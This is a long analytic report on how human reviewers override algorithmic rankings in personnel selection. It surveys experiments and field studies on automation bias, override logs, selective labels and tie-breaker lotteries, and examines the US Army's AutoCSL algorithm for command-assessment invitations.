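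Dietvorst and colleagues also warn that tight limits may not help when people have important information the model lacks. A mission owner could reasonably have a small allowance for general impressions, alongside the separate veto for checked facts. Entering an adjustment takes seconds, while confirming a fact may take a phone call. The evidence for a cap comes from predicting school results. Neumann and colleagues' personnel selection experiment, with participants who had hiring experience, tested only free adjustment.

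### Judging before the ranking appears

A commander who sees the ranking first may never form a separate opinion. *Changing the means of managerial work* (Langer, König and Busch, 2020) tested when to show the ranking in personnel selection. Its 122 participants completed five rounds of choosing among applicants. One group received the software's ranking before reading about the applicants, another received it afterwards, and a third never received one. People who saw the ranking afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions, and their confidence in their ability to select staff grew faster. Commanders might like this procedure for the same reasons, but they could be satisfied with a decision and still have chosen the wrong person.

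*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) provides some evidence that giving a first answer protects people from bad advice. Participants worked through descriptions of medical emergencies, and a recommendation appeared after a delay. In 58 cases, participants had already answered when a wrong recommendation appeared, and they switched to a wrong answer in only 2 of them. In another 12 cases, participants first answered after seeing the wrong recommendation, and 6 of those answers were wrong. But participants chose when to answer, so those who waited may have found their cases difficult.

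Advice can still sway people who have already given their own answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates and later made assisted ones. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's advice (a weight on advice of 0.51), and they moved further under time pressure. A commander with twenty minutes to staff the port could record ten honest ratings and then abandon most of them after seeing the AI's ranking.

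Judging first can also lead people to reject good advice. According to earlier research cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice that is far from their initial judgement, though clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, people who saw the model's prediction first ended up 8 points from it on average, while those who predicted without seeing it were 19 points away. Seeing it first made people less independent, but it also seems to have kept them from making very large errors, because the model was better at the task than they were.

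The best order therefore depends on how good the commander is compared with the software. The two were almost equally good on the port's short list, so a separate opinion is worth more there than it was in the student predictions.

The opposite order, with the AI's suggestions first, may help when recruiters are searching for candidates rather than rating them. NERDS, a research group in Copenhagen, compared candidate lists on a working recruitment platform. The lists were fairest by gender when recruiters first went through the AI's suggestions and then searched manually for more people. These were field data, so recruiters who searched manually may also have differed in other ways.

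The commander at the port could read the ten profiles in random order, without scores, and save a rating for each before the ranking appears. Reading would take 100 minutes at ten minutes a profile, and entering the ratings perhaps another ten. A conscientious commander would do most of that reading anyway, so the procedure mainly adds time for those who would have read only the top six. It can't make the choice fully independent, because the software has already picked the ten. Langer and colleagues' laboratory experiment is the direct test in personnel selection, and the benefits they found were in how people felt about their decisions.

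### Whether explanations help people find errors

An explanation should help a commander tell a good recommendation from a bad one. If it makes both more convincing, the commander will accept more recommendations without making better choices.

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on personnel selection with 1,403 students and human resources employees. Participants received both correct and incorrect advice, and in three of the experiments some participants also saw heatmaps or charts explaining the advice. Incorrect advice made people perform worse because they failed to dismiss it, and the explanations did not reduce this over-reliance.

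*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared how often people followed an AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Neither written nor visual explanations significantly increased the difference.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and members of the public on teaching decisions. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers were also wrong, compared with 76% of the public's. Some of these answers would have been wrong without the AI, but people who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions. When the AI added only written reasoning, the tutors and the public no longer differed significantly. The tutors' experience apparently protected them less when a wrong answer came with an argument.

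This may be because people judge an explanation by how it reads. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking the facts or logic. Suppose the software ranks a technician first, with the explanation that he "holds the required cable certificate", but the certificate expired in March. The explanation makes the mistake harder to notice. If the screen showed the certificate and its date, the commander could find the error without having to doubt the software first.

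*Show me the evidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that get people to consider the evidence themselves from methods that help them understand the AI and its reliability. *Check the box!* also favours showing people more of the underlying detail. Participants whose dashboard heavily condensed the applicants' data spent less time on the screen that presented it.

A mission owner could therefore ask for dated records beside each requirement, and for any written rationale to stay hidden until the commander has rated the candidate. Checking three records for each of ten candidates would take half an hour at a minute per record. The failure of explanations is one of the better-tested findings in personnel selection, but there is much less evidence for showing dated records instead. In *AI Knows Best?*, highlighting the relevant passages made no notable difference to over-reliance, so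 pointing people to the right part of a record may not make them check it.

### When other people can see who followed the AI

Most staffing systems could record how often each commander departs from the ranking. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested what people do when someone who influences their career can see such a record. Almog hired 450 US freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred pictures into categories such as cat, clock and truck. For each picture, workers chose an answer, saw the AI's, and could switch if the two differed. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

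A human resources specialist later scored the workers, and a high score improved their chance of another job at double the pay. In one group, the specialist saw only each worker's final accuracy. In the others, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI.

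Workers switched to the AI's answer for 30.5% of pictures when their switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible. For pictures on which they and the AI disagreed, the switch rate fell from 64% to 56%. Final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

The workers whose switching was visible took about two seconds longer over their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also accepted fewer of the AI's answers without getting any better at spotting its mistakes. Almog simulated what would have happened if the private group had rejected a random 14% of the AI answers they accepted, and the loss of accuracy was almost the same as in the visible group.

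The workers' fear of looking dependent on the AI was reasonable. Almog rehired some of them and paid them to predict which of their colleagues would be most accurate, and these workers marked colleagues down for using the AI. Three switches lowered a colleague's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong record made no difference. Some said this had only raised expectations of them.

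In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own is below the AI's accuracy, here 85%. If being seen to switch feels as bad as losing ten percentage points of accuracy, the worker switches only when less than 75% confident. Between 75% and 85%, the worker keeps an answer that is less likely to be right than the AI's. If the evaluator rewarded use of the AI, workers would instead abandon answers that were better than the AI's.

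### What follows for override logs and written reasons

Commanders may worry more about looking disobedient than about looking dependent on the software. If headquarters paid for it and the monthly report lists every override, a commander will probably guess that agreeing is the safe choice. Almog's experiment can't show whether commanders would lean toward agreeing or overriding, but it shows that people may change their answers to suit what they think an evaluator wants, even when the evaluator has been told to consider only accuracy.

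Requiring a written reason only for departures from the list further discourages overrides. Suppose the software's choice for a post has a 60% chance of success, and the commander correctly believes that another candidate has a 68% chance. If the commander would give up ten percentage points in the chance of success to avoid the form and a superior's likely questions, the commander accepts the weaker candidate.

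Discouraging overrides isn't always bad, because the first ones a form deters may be those based on a vague impression. But the form most deters the people who most mind the paperwork and questions. A cautious commander with a good reason may give up, while a stubborn one with a poor reason writes two sentences and carries on. The form also makes the log misleading, because a low override rate may mean only that overriding is a nuisance.

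Telling commanders that they are responsible is unlikely to solve this. In *Check the box!*, people who had read that they were responsible for the decision did not check the data more than others. However, the paper cites older flight-simulator research in which making people responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. A second reviewer isn't a dependable remedy either. In another simulator study cited there, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

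In a fairer procedure, the commander would write the same kind of short reason for each of the ten candidates before seeing the ranking, whether or not the decision matches it. In its guidance on match rationales, OPM already expects officials to record an independent conclusion. The log should also show when a commander accepted a recommendation after first preferring someone else, because a log of only overrides would miss every case in which the ranking changed the commander's mind.

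Writing reasons for all ten names takes twenty minutes at two minutes each, compared with two minutes for a single override under the one-sided rule. Commanders in a hurry may start pasting in stock phrases, which would defeat the purpose. Almog's evidence comes from blurred pictures and concerns visibility rather than compulsory reasons, so it supports this procedure for personnel selection only by analogy. An agency could test the procedure by asking half its commanders for a reason on every name and the other half only for departures from the list, then comparing how often each group overrides the list and how many planted errors it catches.

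## What employers' records show about overrides and results

Employers that fill the same job hundreds of times can check how people hired against a recommendation turned out. Field studies of these employers use real candidates and records of what happened to at least those who were selected.

### Recruiters who hired against a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service work. They could not name the job but compared it to data entry, call-centre work and marking standardized tests. Each worker did one main task alone. Workers received several weeks of paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days, so the firms cared a great deal about how long people stayed.

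The firms bought an online test from a data company. Applicants answered questions about technical skills, personality, cognitive ability and situations at work, and an algorithm used the answers to rate them green for high potential (48% of applicants), yellow for moderate potential (32%) or red, the lowest rating (20%). The firms encouraged recruiters to use the colours but let them hire anyone, which is the free-override arrangement.

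Different locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. The records cover nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after testing began. People hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer, after adjustment for location, date and local conditions. So a recommendation that recruiters could ignore was still better than none, as in Neumann and colleagues' experiment.

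Hoffman and colleagues then looked at whether recruiters who overrode the colours more frequently got better results. They counted an exception each time a recruiter hired a yellow applicant ahead of an unhired green one, or a red applicant ahead of an unhired yellow or green one. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool of applicants. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs. A recruiter who hires one green and one yellow has put the yellow ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have put each ahead of three greens, making the maximum of six, so the recruiter's exception rate is 2/6, or 33%.

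The average exception rate was 22%. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if recruiters made exceptions only when they knew something useful. Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) went with stays about 6% shorter. For someone who would otherwise have stayed 99 days, that is six days. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test. An exception rate one standard deviation higher reduced the average improvement by over half.

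### Did the overrides cause the shorter stays?

The firms' records show who started work but not who received an offer. A recruiter who offered the job to every green applicant and hired a yellow only after they all declined would appear to have overridden the test. The same problem arises in the port case when a supervisor refuses to release Lieutenant Brandt. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this should happen less often, and the result held.

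The 6% effect is also larger than the differences between colours seem to explain. In a pool with the average mix of colours and the average hiring rate, raising the exception rate by ten points means replacing roughly one green hire in eight with a red, or one in five with a yellow. Greens stayed 12 days longer than yellows and 30 days longer than reds, so either swap would shorten the average stay by only 2% or 3%. The rest of the effect probably has another cause. Recruiters who often overrode the test may also have chosen badly among applicants of the same colour, or may have had jobs that were harder to fill in ways the data didn't measure. A firm that banned exceptions might then recover only part of the loss.

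More direct evidence comes from applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month and the firm hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is too noisy to rely on. The comparison with reds is clearer, with passed-over greens staying roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and passed-over yellows 12% longer. These applicants were still available months later and were eventually hired, so they may not resemble those who were never hired.

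A recruiter might reasonably accept a shorter stay from a faster worker. The researchers also had data on output per hour for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms. Recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people. Their hires' estimated output was slightly lower, but the true difference could easily be zero.

Neither measure covers teamwork, because these workers did not work in teams. The recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private impressions may be more useful in skilled and complex work. They cite research in which expert reviewers' judgement of scientific proposals added information that CVs and other measures lacked.

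### An algorithm against résumé screeners

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment on hiring for more skilled work. About 40,000 people applied to a large company for jobs as software engineers working in teams. An algorithm trained on the company's past applications estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of a job offer. A random draw gave each of the 800 either an automatic interview or the usual human screening. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

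Human screeners would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway. The automatic interviews added about another 30%, whom the algorithm approved but the screeners would have rejected. Compared with candidates both would have chosen, they were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. After joining, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. This measure is crude, since a good programmer may solve a problem in fewer lines, but colleagues reviewed every contribution and the company did not reward volume.

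Each of those human rejections would have been an override, and on average they would have lost the company good engineers. The gains came from candidates who had attended less prestigious colleges, had no employee referral or had no previous experience. The screeners had the same résumés as the algorithm, so they erred in how they weighed the facts.

The random draw covered only people the algorithm had approved, so it provides much less evidence about the opposite kind of override, in which a person adds someone the software ranked low. The port commander does this by bringing in Sergeant Okafor from 14th place.

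Cowgill also measured how much experienced staff deferred to an algorithm in their own job, which is rarely measured. Screeners who didn't know the algorithm's choice approved 60% of its candidates, excluding those who withdrew, while screeners who knew it approved 85%. By the room-for-change method, the advice closed about five-eighths of the gap between 60% and full agreement. But the second group's candidates were already guaranteed an interview, so disagreeing would have changed nothing, and some screeners may have agreed because it was easier.

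The second group also rated each candidate from 1 to 5. The ratings partly predicted who would pass the interviews, but they added nothing once Cowgill accounted for the algorithm's score. The screeners already knew that the algorithm had approved the candidate, so their ratings are a poor test of what independent human judgement could add.

Cowgill attributes the algorithm's success partly to human inconsistency. Recruiters who usually turned down applicants from unknown colleges occasionally interviewed one, perhaps because they were in a good mood, and the algorithm learned from the results. If every commander accepted every ranking, later versions of the software would learn almost nothing about the people it ranks low. An override can therefore help the next commander even if it doesn't help the current mission, as long as someone records how it turned out.

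### Who gets contacted at Jobindex

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people about vacancies. Since 2023, the portal's software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they may check or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months to see how each way of working affected gender balance.

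Their measure divides the selection rate for women by the rate for men. If recruiters contact 8 of every 1,000 women in the database and 10 of every 1,000 men, the ratio is 0.8. Equal rates would give a ratio of 1.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, without human review | 0.70 |
| People recruiters contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| People recruiters contacted after skipping the list and searching manually | 0.81 |
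| People recruiters found by manual search after checking the list | 0.88 |
| Everyone recruiters contacted when they checked the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters' choices from the AI's list were more balanced than its top recommendations, even though the search results hid names, photos and gender. Balance also improved as recruiters looked more closely. When they searched without the AI's list, the ratio rose from 0.69 among candidates who appeared on their screens to 0.81 among those they contacted.

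The comparison between checking and skipping is weaker, because recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the recommendations. They often based this on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. Where they checked the list, the AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71. The average of 0.70 across all vacancies implies a ratio of about 0.68 where they skipped it. The two sets of vacancies therefore differed by about 0.03 before recruiters chose any candidates, and the final lists differed by only 0.04. Much of the apparent benefit of combining AI and manual search could come from differences between the vacancies.

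A ratio below 1 doesn't prove bias either, because Kaya and Bogers compare the people contacted with everyone in the database, qualified or not. A vacancy for an electrician therefore tends to produce a low ratio whatever the recruiter does. Jobindex's records show that human review changes who gets considered. But Jobindex doesn't know whom employers eventually hired, so there is no way to tell from its records whether the people added did the job better.

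Software can sometimes correct human reviewers. In an earlier field experiment by Avery, an economist at Monash University, and others, human evaluators rated female applicants lower than male applicants, and showing them the AI's scores closed the gap. A mission owner would need to know whether the errors in their own system come from the software or the reviewer before relying on either to correct the other.

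### Giving recruiters more evidence

In the screening studies so far, the software mostly reordered information already in the application. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (previously titled "Better Together"), Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested software that produces new evidence. An AI system interviews each candidate for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions, sets a short coding task for technical roles and then rates each skill.

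In their first experiment, the researchers advertised four technical jobs. Of 4,323 applicants, 1,108 completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each of these either to a recruiter who saw only the résumé and an automatic résumé score, or to one who also saw the interview report. Both kinds of recruiter drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager who didn't know which list a person came from conducted the final interview. Of the people shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

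With only 140 finalists, the true difference could be from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Each recruiter also worked in only one condition, so differences in recruiters' skill may account for part of the gap.

A second experiment used the AI interview in ordinary hiring for a junior programming job with 34,493 applicants. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from the group with the AI interview and 35 from the group without it. The pass rate was 54% with the AI interview and 34% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it.

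The reports seem to help most when there is little written information about a candidate, since a senior engineer's résumé already contains much of what an interview would reveal. Aka and colleagues used 4,372 past candidates for 183 roles to test how well a statistical model could predict who would pass the final interview. For junior candidates, adding the AI interview raised the model's score from 0.62 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. For everyone else, it rose from 0.78 to 0.86, less than half the gain for junior candidates.

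Part of the benefit came from catching exaggerated résumés. In the second experiment, 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their résumé but showed no ability in it. An outside programmer who reviewed 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had shown a skill.

Two of the researchers were affiliated with micro1, the company that makes the interview software. The researchers used another interview as the outcome measure and did not follow the finalists into the job to see whether they were productive or stayed.

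### Nobody sees how the rejected candidate would have done

All of these studies can observe performance only for the people who were selected, which statisticians call the selective-labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains it with small loans. If a loan officer approves an applicant whom the AI would have refused, the lender soon finds out who was right, but if the officer refuses someone the AI would have approved, there is no repayment record to check.

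If a port commander overrides the AI's ranking and picks Okafor instead of Brandt, the value of the override is the difference between how well Okafor does and how well Brandt would have done, but the commander sees only how Okafor does.

Suppose a headquarters fills 100 posts and overrides the software in 20 of them, and 14 of the 20 people chosen that way succeed. The overrides led to six fewer successes if all 20 of the people they displaced would have succeeded, and 14 more if none would have. The records alone can't narrow that range.

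Even if the other 80 posts had a success rate of 80%, the overrides' 70% rate would not show that overriding did harm. Commanders may override mostly when the software's candidate has a serious problem, such as Sergeant Ruiz's surgery, or when the post is unusually hard to fill. In such posts, 70% could be an excellent result.

To estimate how rejected people would have done, researchers often assume they would have done about as well as selected people with similar records. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) uses this assumption to study how a Fortune 500 company chose whom to interview for consulting, finance and data-science jobs. The company hired 10% of the people its recruiters picked for interview. The estimated hiring rate was 32% for a conventional algorithm's picks and 27% for the picks of an algorithm that deliberately tried less familiar kinds of applicant.

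Those estimates are wrong if the recruiters noticed something that the data left out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that such hidden information makes the selective-labels problem harder. The same difficulty arises when a commander has private knowledge of the candidates.

Li and colleagues could test whether screeners spot quality beyond the recorded facts because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were stricter than others. If they could, the strict screeners' picks should have done better. They did no better, which suggests that the screeners had little useful private knowledge. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) generalizes this idea. When several people with different standards judge similar cases, the results of cases one person accepted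 help to show how cases another rejected would have turned out. A headquarters with several staffing officers could assign requests to them at random and run the same test.

Another partial remedy is to follow the people who weren't chosen. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment on AI-assessed interviews, tracked applicants into their later jobs and found that the AI's assessments predicted their success substantially better than human recruiters did. An armed force could look up how the reservists it didn't select performed on other assignments, though doing well at an airfield doesn't prove that someone would have done well at the port.

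### A coin flip between near-equals

Employers can measure what an override is worth if they sometimes use a lottery to decide who goes. Researchers already use lotteries among people with middling scores, in a method called a tie-breaker design. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) gives the example of scholarships. The strongest applicants receive one, the weakest don't, and a lottery decides among those in the middle. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) identifies the earliest version as one from 1969 that used chance only to choose between people with identical scores.

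The alternative is to compare people just above a fixed cut-off with people just below it, which needs many more cases. In Owen and Varian's simplest model, where results change in a straight line with the score and half the people receive the scholarship, the gain in statistical efficiency from a lottery is:

efficiency relative to a cut-off = 1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

Here Δ is the share of people in the lottery. If half of them are in it, the study is about 2.3 times as efficient as a plain cut-off study, so it needs less than half as many people for the same precision. If only a tenth are in it, the study is 6% more efficient. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs*, drop the straight-line assumption and find that a cut-off study needs about 2.8 times as many people as one with a lottery to estimate the effect at a single score.

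A headquarters could measure the effect of overrides by holding a lottery when the commander and the software disagree, just as a scholarship lottery measures the effect of a scholarship. The commander would first choose without seeing the software's ranking. If the commander wanted Okafor for the last place on the team and the software preferred Brandt by a small margin, a coin flip would decide which of them went. After many such flips, the headquarters could compare the results of the commanders' candidates with those of the software's. Because each pair had nearly the same score, a consistent advantage for the commanders' candidates would mean that commanders know something that the score doesn't include.

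The person judging the results shouldn't know who picked each candidate. Cowgill's interviewers didn't know, but a commander who lost the coin flip will, and may give Brandt the dull jobs for ninety days. It would be fairer to use an outside assessor or a plain fact, such as the date a link started working.

Commanders would also need to keep their veto for a confirmed "broken leg", such as a sergeant being in hospital, because an experiment wouldn't justify sending someone unfit for the mission. The lottery would therefore leave out these overrides, which are probably the most valuable. It would also provide little evidence about large departures from the ranking, such as choosing the ninth name over the second.

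The main obstacle is sample size. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 80% would take about 160 near-tied disagreements settled by coin flip, and detecting a difference between 60% and 70% would take about 700. If such disagreements arise in one post out of ten, the smaller study needs 1,600 posts. That is feasible for a system that fills thousands of short assignments a year, but not for an agency that has repaired twelve ports.

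### What could carry over to a short, unusual mission

Cowgill's result on agreement seems the most likely to apply at the port. It came from experienced people assessing skilled candidates from their files, and it matches the laboratory finding that people shift their choices towards a recommendation they can see. A commander who knows the candidates only from their files would probably respond similarly, although the stakes would be higher.

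The evidence that overrides do harm depends on the job. The software in Hoffman and colleagues' study and in Cowgill's drew on many past cases of the same work, which port-repair software would lack. Length of stay also means little on a mission with a fixed end date, where the commander cares whether the network works. The warning about confidence still applies. The recruiters in Hoffman and colleagues' study could draw on interviews as well as résumés, yet those who overruled the test more often tended to hire people who left sooner. A commander reading the profiles of ten strangers has less information than those recruiters did, though one who served with Okafor on last year's repair has more.

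Aka and colleagues' approach may suit an unusual mission best, because it doesn't need a history of similar missions. The port software has no column for fibre-optic cable, and a reservist's profile may contain little about it. The commander could give each of the ten candidates a 30-minute remote exercise in finding a fault on a fibre network, which would take five hours of their time in total. The exercise should be compulsory and done during duty hours, or the busiest engineers may skip it.

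## Military boards that use algorithms to screen files

Starting in 2020, the US Army brought candidates for battalion command to Fort Knox, Kentucky, for several days of tests and interviews. It wanted more evidence than a paper file could give about people who might lead several hundred soldiers. In 2023 this Command Assessment Program (CAP) took nearly 500 soldiers to run, so the Army could not test everyone who wanted a command. That year it used an algorithm in the first round of choosing whom to invite.

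### One night and one morning

Boards of senior officers used to read the files and rank candidates for invitation to the assessment. According to DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations*, Al Eggerton, a senior personnel official, asked whether automation could save him from running two boards, one before the assessment and one during it. Col. Kristin Saling's team at Army Human Resources Command built a model called AutoCSL, named after the centralized selection list the Army uses to fill battalion commands.

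The model used three parts of each evaluation in an officer's file. One is a comment of a few hundred characters by the senior rater, who is typically the superior of the officer's supervisor. The other two are category ratings of the officer, one from the senior rater and one from the rater. The senior rater can put at most 49% of officers in the top category, and the rater has a similar limit.

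Maj. Tom Malejko, the team's data scientist, chose a random forest, a model that passes each evaluation through many decision trees (chains of simple questions about the data) and combines the results into one score. The team trained it on about 300,000 past evaluations. More complex models were barely more accurate, and with this one the staff could look up why an evaluation got its score. The model stopped learning once training ended, so the same file should get the same score every time, unlike the CVs that Privacy International sent to Talenteria.

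The team ran the algorithm on a Thursday night and sent the ranked list to the Army's branches, which are career fields such as infantry and military intelligence. On Friday morning the branches checked the list and could ask for changes. The general had it by about 2 pm. According to an Army statement on DVIDS, the US military's media service, career managers reviewed the list, the commanding general approved it and the Army published it on 19 July 2023. The process replaced eight boards and took less than 18 hours instead of six to eight weeks.

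Saling had earlier planned a longer human check. Federal News Network's *Army pilots using AI to streamline selection boards* describes a pilot, apparently in 2022, in which a model trained on 140,000 evaluations would rank about 1,800 records alongside the ordinary board. If the pilot worked, generals would spend about three days on quality control instead of three weeks reading files. In 2023, the check before the invitations went out took career managers a morning, and one general then gave approval.

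Senior officers still read files after the assessment. Vestal (2023), in *CAP25 closes with largest assessment of candidates to date*, describes a new Job Performance Panel that met at that stage and produced the order of merit list, the ranking from which the Army fills commands. The panel considered only officers who had passed the assessment, so if the algorithm left someone out and nobody put that person back, the panel never saw the file.

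### Two minutes a file

The boards that the algorithm replaced did not read files closely either. Col. Bob O'Brien, who ran CAP, said that each member spent an average of two minutes or less on a file before deciding whether the candidate should command (Pilgrim, 2023, *Army Command Assessment Program ‘turning heads’ in fourth year of leadership selections*).

A board could face more than 1,000 files, according to Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders*. At two minutes each, 1,000 files take one member about 33 hours, a small part of the six to eight weeks. The rest went to steps such as the branches' review and the general's approval, which the Army also shortened in 2023. Comparing eight weeks with 18 hours therefore overstates how much reading the algorithm saved, although the senior officers no longer had to travel to Fort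 Knox.

Boards also had little to read. A former officer who took part in three CAP selections told Task & Purpose that boards generally looked at five evaluations, and that the comment that mattered most in each averaged 18 words. Those comments would total about 90 words per candidate.

It is less clear how much of the file the algorithm used. O'Brien said it used the same information as the board, except for the official photo. In Malejko's more detailed account, it used only the comment and the two boxes. If so, the algorithm did not have the one-page sheet of past posts and deployments that board members had, and could not take into account an unusual deployment that a person could notice on that sheet within two minutes.

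### What the 96.4% measures

Malejko reported that the model scored 96.4% of evaluations within half a point of the human score. This figure describes single evaluations, but the Army has to decide which officers to invite. If a file holds five evaluations and errors are independent, about one file in six contains at least one score that is off by more than half a point. Most of these errors would matter little after the five scores were averaged, but they matter for officers near the cut-off, and the figure doesn't measure how many of those officers ended up on the wrong side of it.

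An Air Force test shows how an algorithm with a small average error can still screen people out. In *Deep Neural Networks*, Newton and Masaitis tried to reproduce the scores of a board at Air Force Special Operations Command, where about 15 senior officers rate each record from 6 to 10. They trained a neural network on the records of three-quarters of the 332 flying officers the board had considered in 2020, then tested it on the other 83. The network used career data such as schooling and aircraft flown, but none of the written comments.

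The network's scores were off by 0.145 points on average and never by more than 0.67. It agreed with the board about 78 of the 83 officers, or 94%. But it found only 38 of the 43 officers the board had put above its cut-off, so it would have dropped 12% of the people the board wanted.

The network's mistakes went both ways, although in the test group it admitted nobody whom the board had rejected. Newton and Masaitis set the network's cut-off to fill the same 160 places as the board had, so every wrongful exclusion gave somebody else a place. The five places must therefore have gone to officers in the training group whom the board had turned down.

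Both tests also use the board's score as the right answer. A model that copied the old boards perfectly would copy their mistakes, and the Army had created CAP because it thought the boards made many. In one group of 30 officers, the officer ranked last on the board's file-based list came first in CAP's assessment.

Saling's team examined the cases in which the model and the human reviewers disagreed most. They found that reviewers had missed something in some cases and been harsh in others, and Saling thought the model's score was fairer in several. That is a good reason not to count every disagreement as the model's error. The 96.4% figure therefore isn't quite a measure of accuracy, since the model may have been right in some of the remaining 3.6% of cases.

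### Who came back onto the list

Officials have described five sets of human corrections at different times, and the counts probably overlap.

| Correction | Officers | When | How the officer got back in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions by the branches | A little over a dozen | 2023 | Leaders nominated a strong performer they thought the algorithm had overlooked |
| File the algorithm should have looked at | 1 | 2023 | Staff found the omission when they checked the results |
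| "Walk-ons" | 18 | 2023 | The officer obtained a three-star general's endorsement |
| Omissions linked to the wording of military intelligence evaluations | More than 30 | One year, probably 2023 | Staff invited them |
| Later omissions | A handful | 2024 | Staff added them |

The last two rows come from Maj. Gen. Hope Rampy, the head of Human Resources Command, who spoke at an Army conference in October 2025. Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process* dates the handful to "last year" and gives no date for the 30. MeriTalk's account of the same event attributes the 30 to early versions of the algorithm and puts later errors at fewer than five a year.

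Rampy also said that the Army had used such algorithms for four years, which is true only if the count starts with the 2022 pilot. The human board still produced the invitations that year, so nobody would have needed to be restored. Since 2024 is accounted for and errors have been low since then, the 30 cases most likely date from 2023.

If so, the 30 may not be extra people. The branches' substitutions and the 18 walk-ons entered by separate routes. With the one officer whom staff found, they total between 31 and 34, so "more than 30" could be that year's total, with the intelligence officers as the largest or most memorable part of it. If the groups are entirely separate, the total is above 60. The first reading seems more natural, but the match could be a coincidence.

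To judge either number, it helps to know how many officers the Army invited. It said only that the algorithm produced roughly as many invitations as in earlier years. In the first cycle, according to the U.S. Army's *Officers vie for battalion command positions under new assessment process*, about 1,800 officers were eligible, close to 1,100 opted in and 800 received invitations. An inspector general's investigation later counted 811 candidates for battalion command in the 2023 cycle. The invitation list was therefore probably a little over 800 names, give or take those who declined. (The figure of nearly 2,000 that Vestal gives for that autumn also includes colonels, sergeants major and other groups.)

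The officers whom humans restored, some 32 in all, came from the group the algorithm had left out, which was far smaller than 811. If the pool was the same size as in the first cycle, the algorithm excluded around 300 people, and humans reversed more than one in ten of those exclusions. Measured against the 811, the corrections come to only about 4%. Officials haven't said how many officers lost a place through the substitutions, though the word "substitutions" suggests that some did.

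### Eighteen walk-ons

Only eighteen officers used the offer to walk on, which O'Brien said "tells us our candidate pool using that algorithmic scrape was pretty accurate."

The number of walk-ons indicates how good the list was only if most wrongly excluded officers came forward and succeeded. Otherwise, a very good list and a rather poor one could produce the same number. For example, there would be 18 walk-ons if the algorithm wrongly left out 20 officers and 90% of them got an endorsement, or if it wrongly left out 60 and 30% got one.

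One reason to expect the lower rate is that an officer needed a three-star general, one of the most senior people in the Army, to support a claim that the system had made a mistake. An officer on such a general's staff can ask in person, but one at a remote post may never have met a three-star general and might reasonably not want their first conversation to be a complaint. O'Brien's 18 also includes only officers who got the endorsement, not those who were refused or didn't dare to ask.

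An excluded lieutenant colonel could try again the next year instead of asking for a favour, because the Army had just dropped a rule that limited officers to three years of competing. Other excluded officers may not have minded much. On average, about 40% of eligible officers had declined to be considered since 2019, and 54% declined in 2024, according to *More than Half of Senior Army Officers Are Turning Down Command Consideration* (2024). The main reasons were personal and family circumstances. Everyone the algorithm screened had opted in, but some had presumably hesitated first, and they may have decided not to compete again after being excluded.

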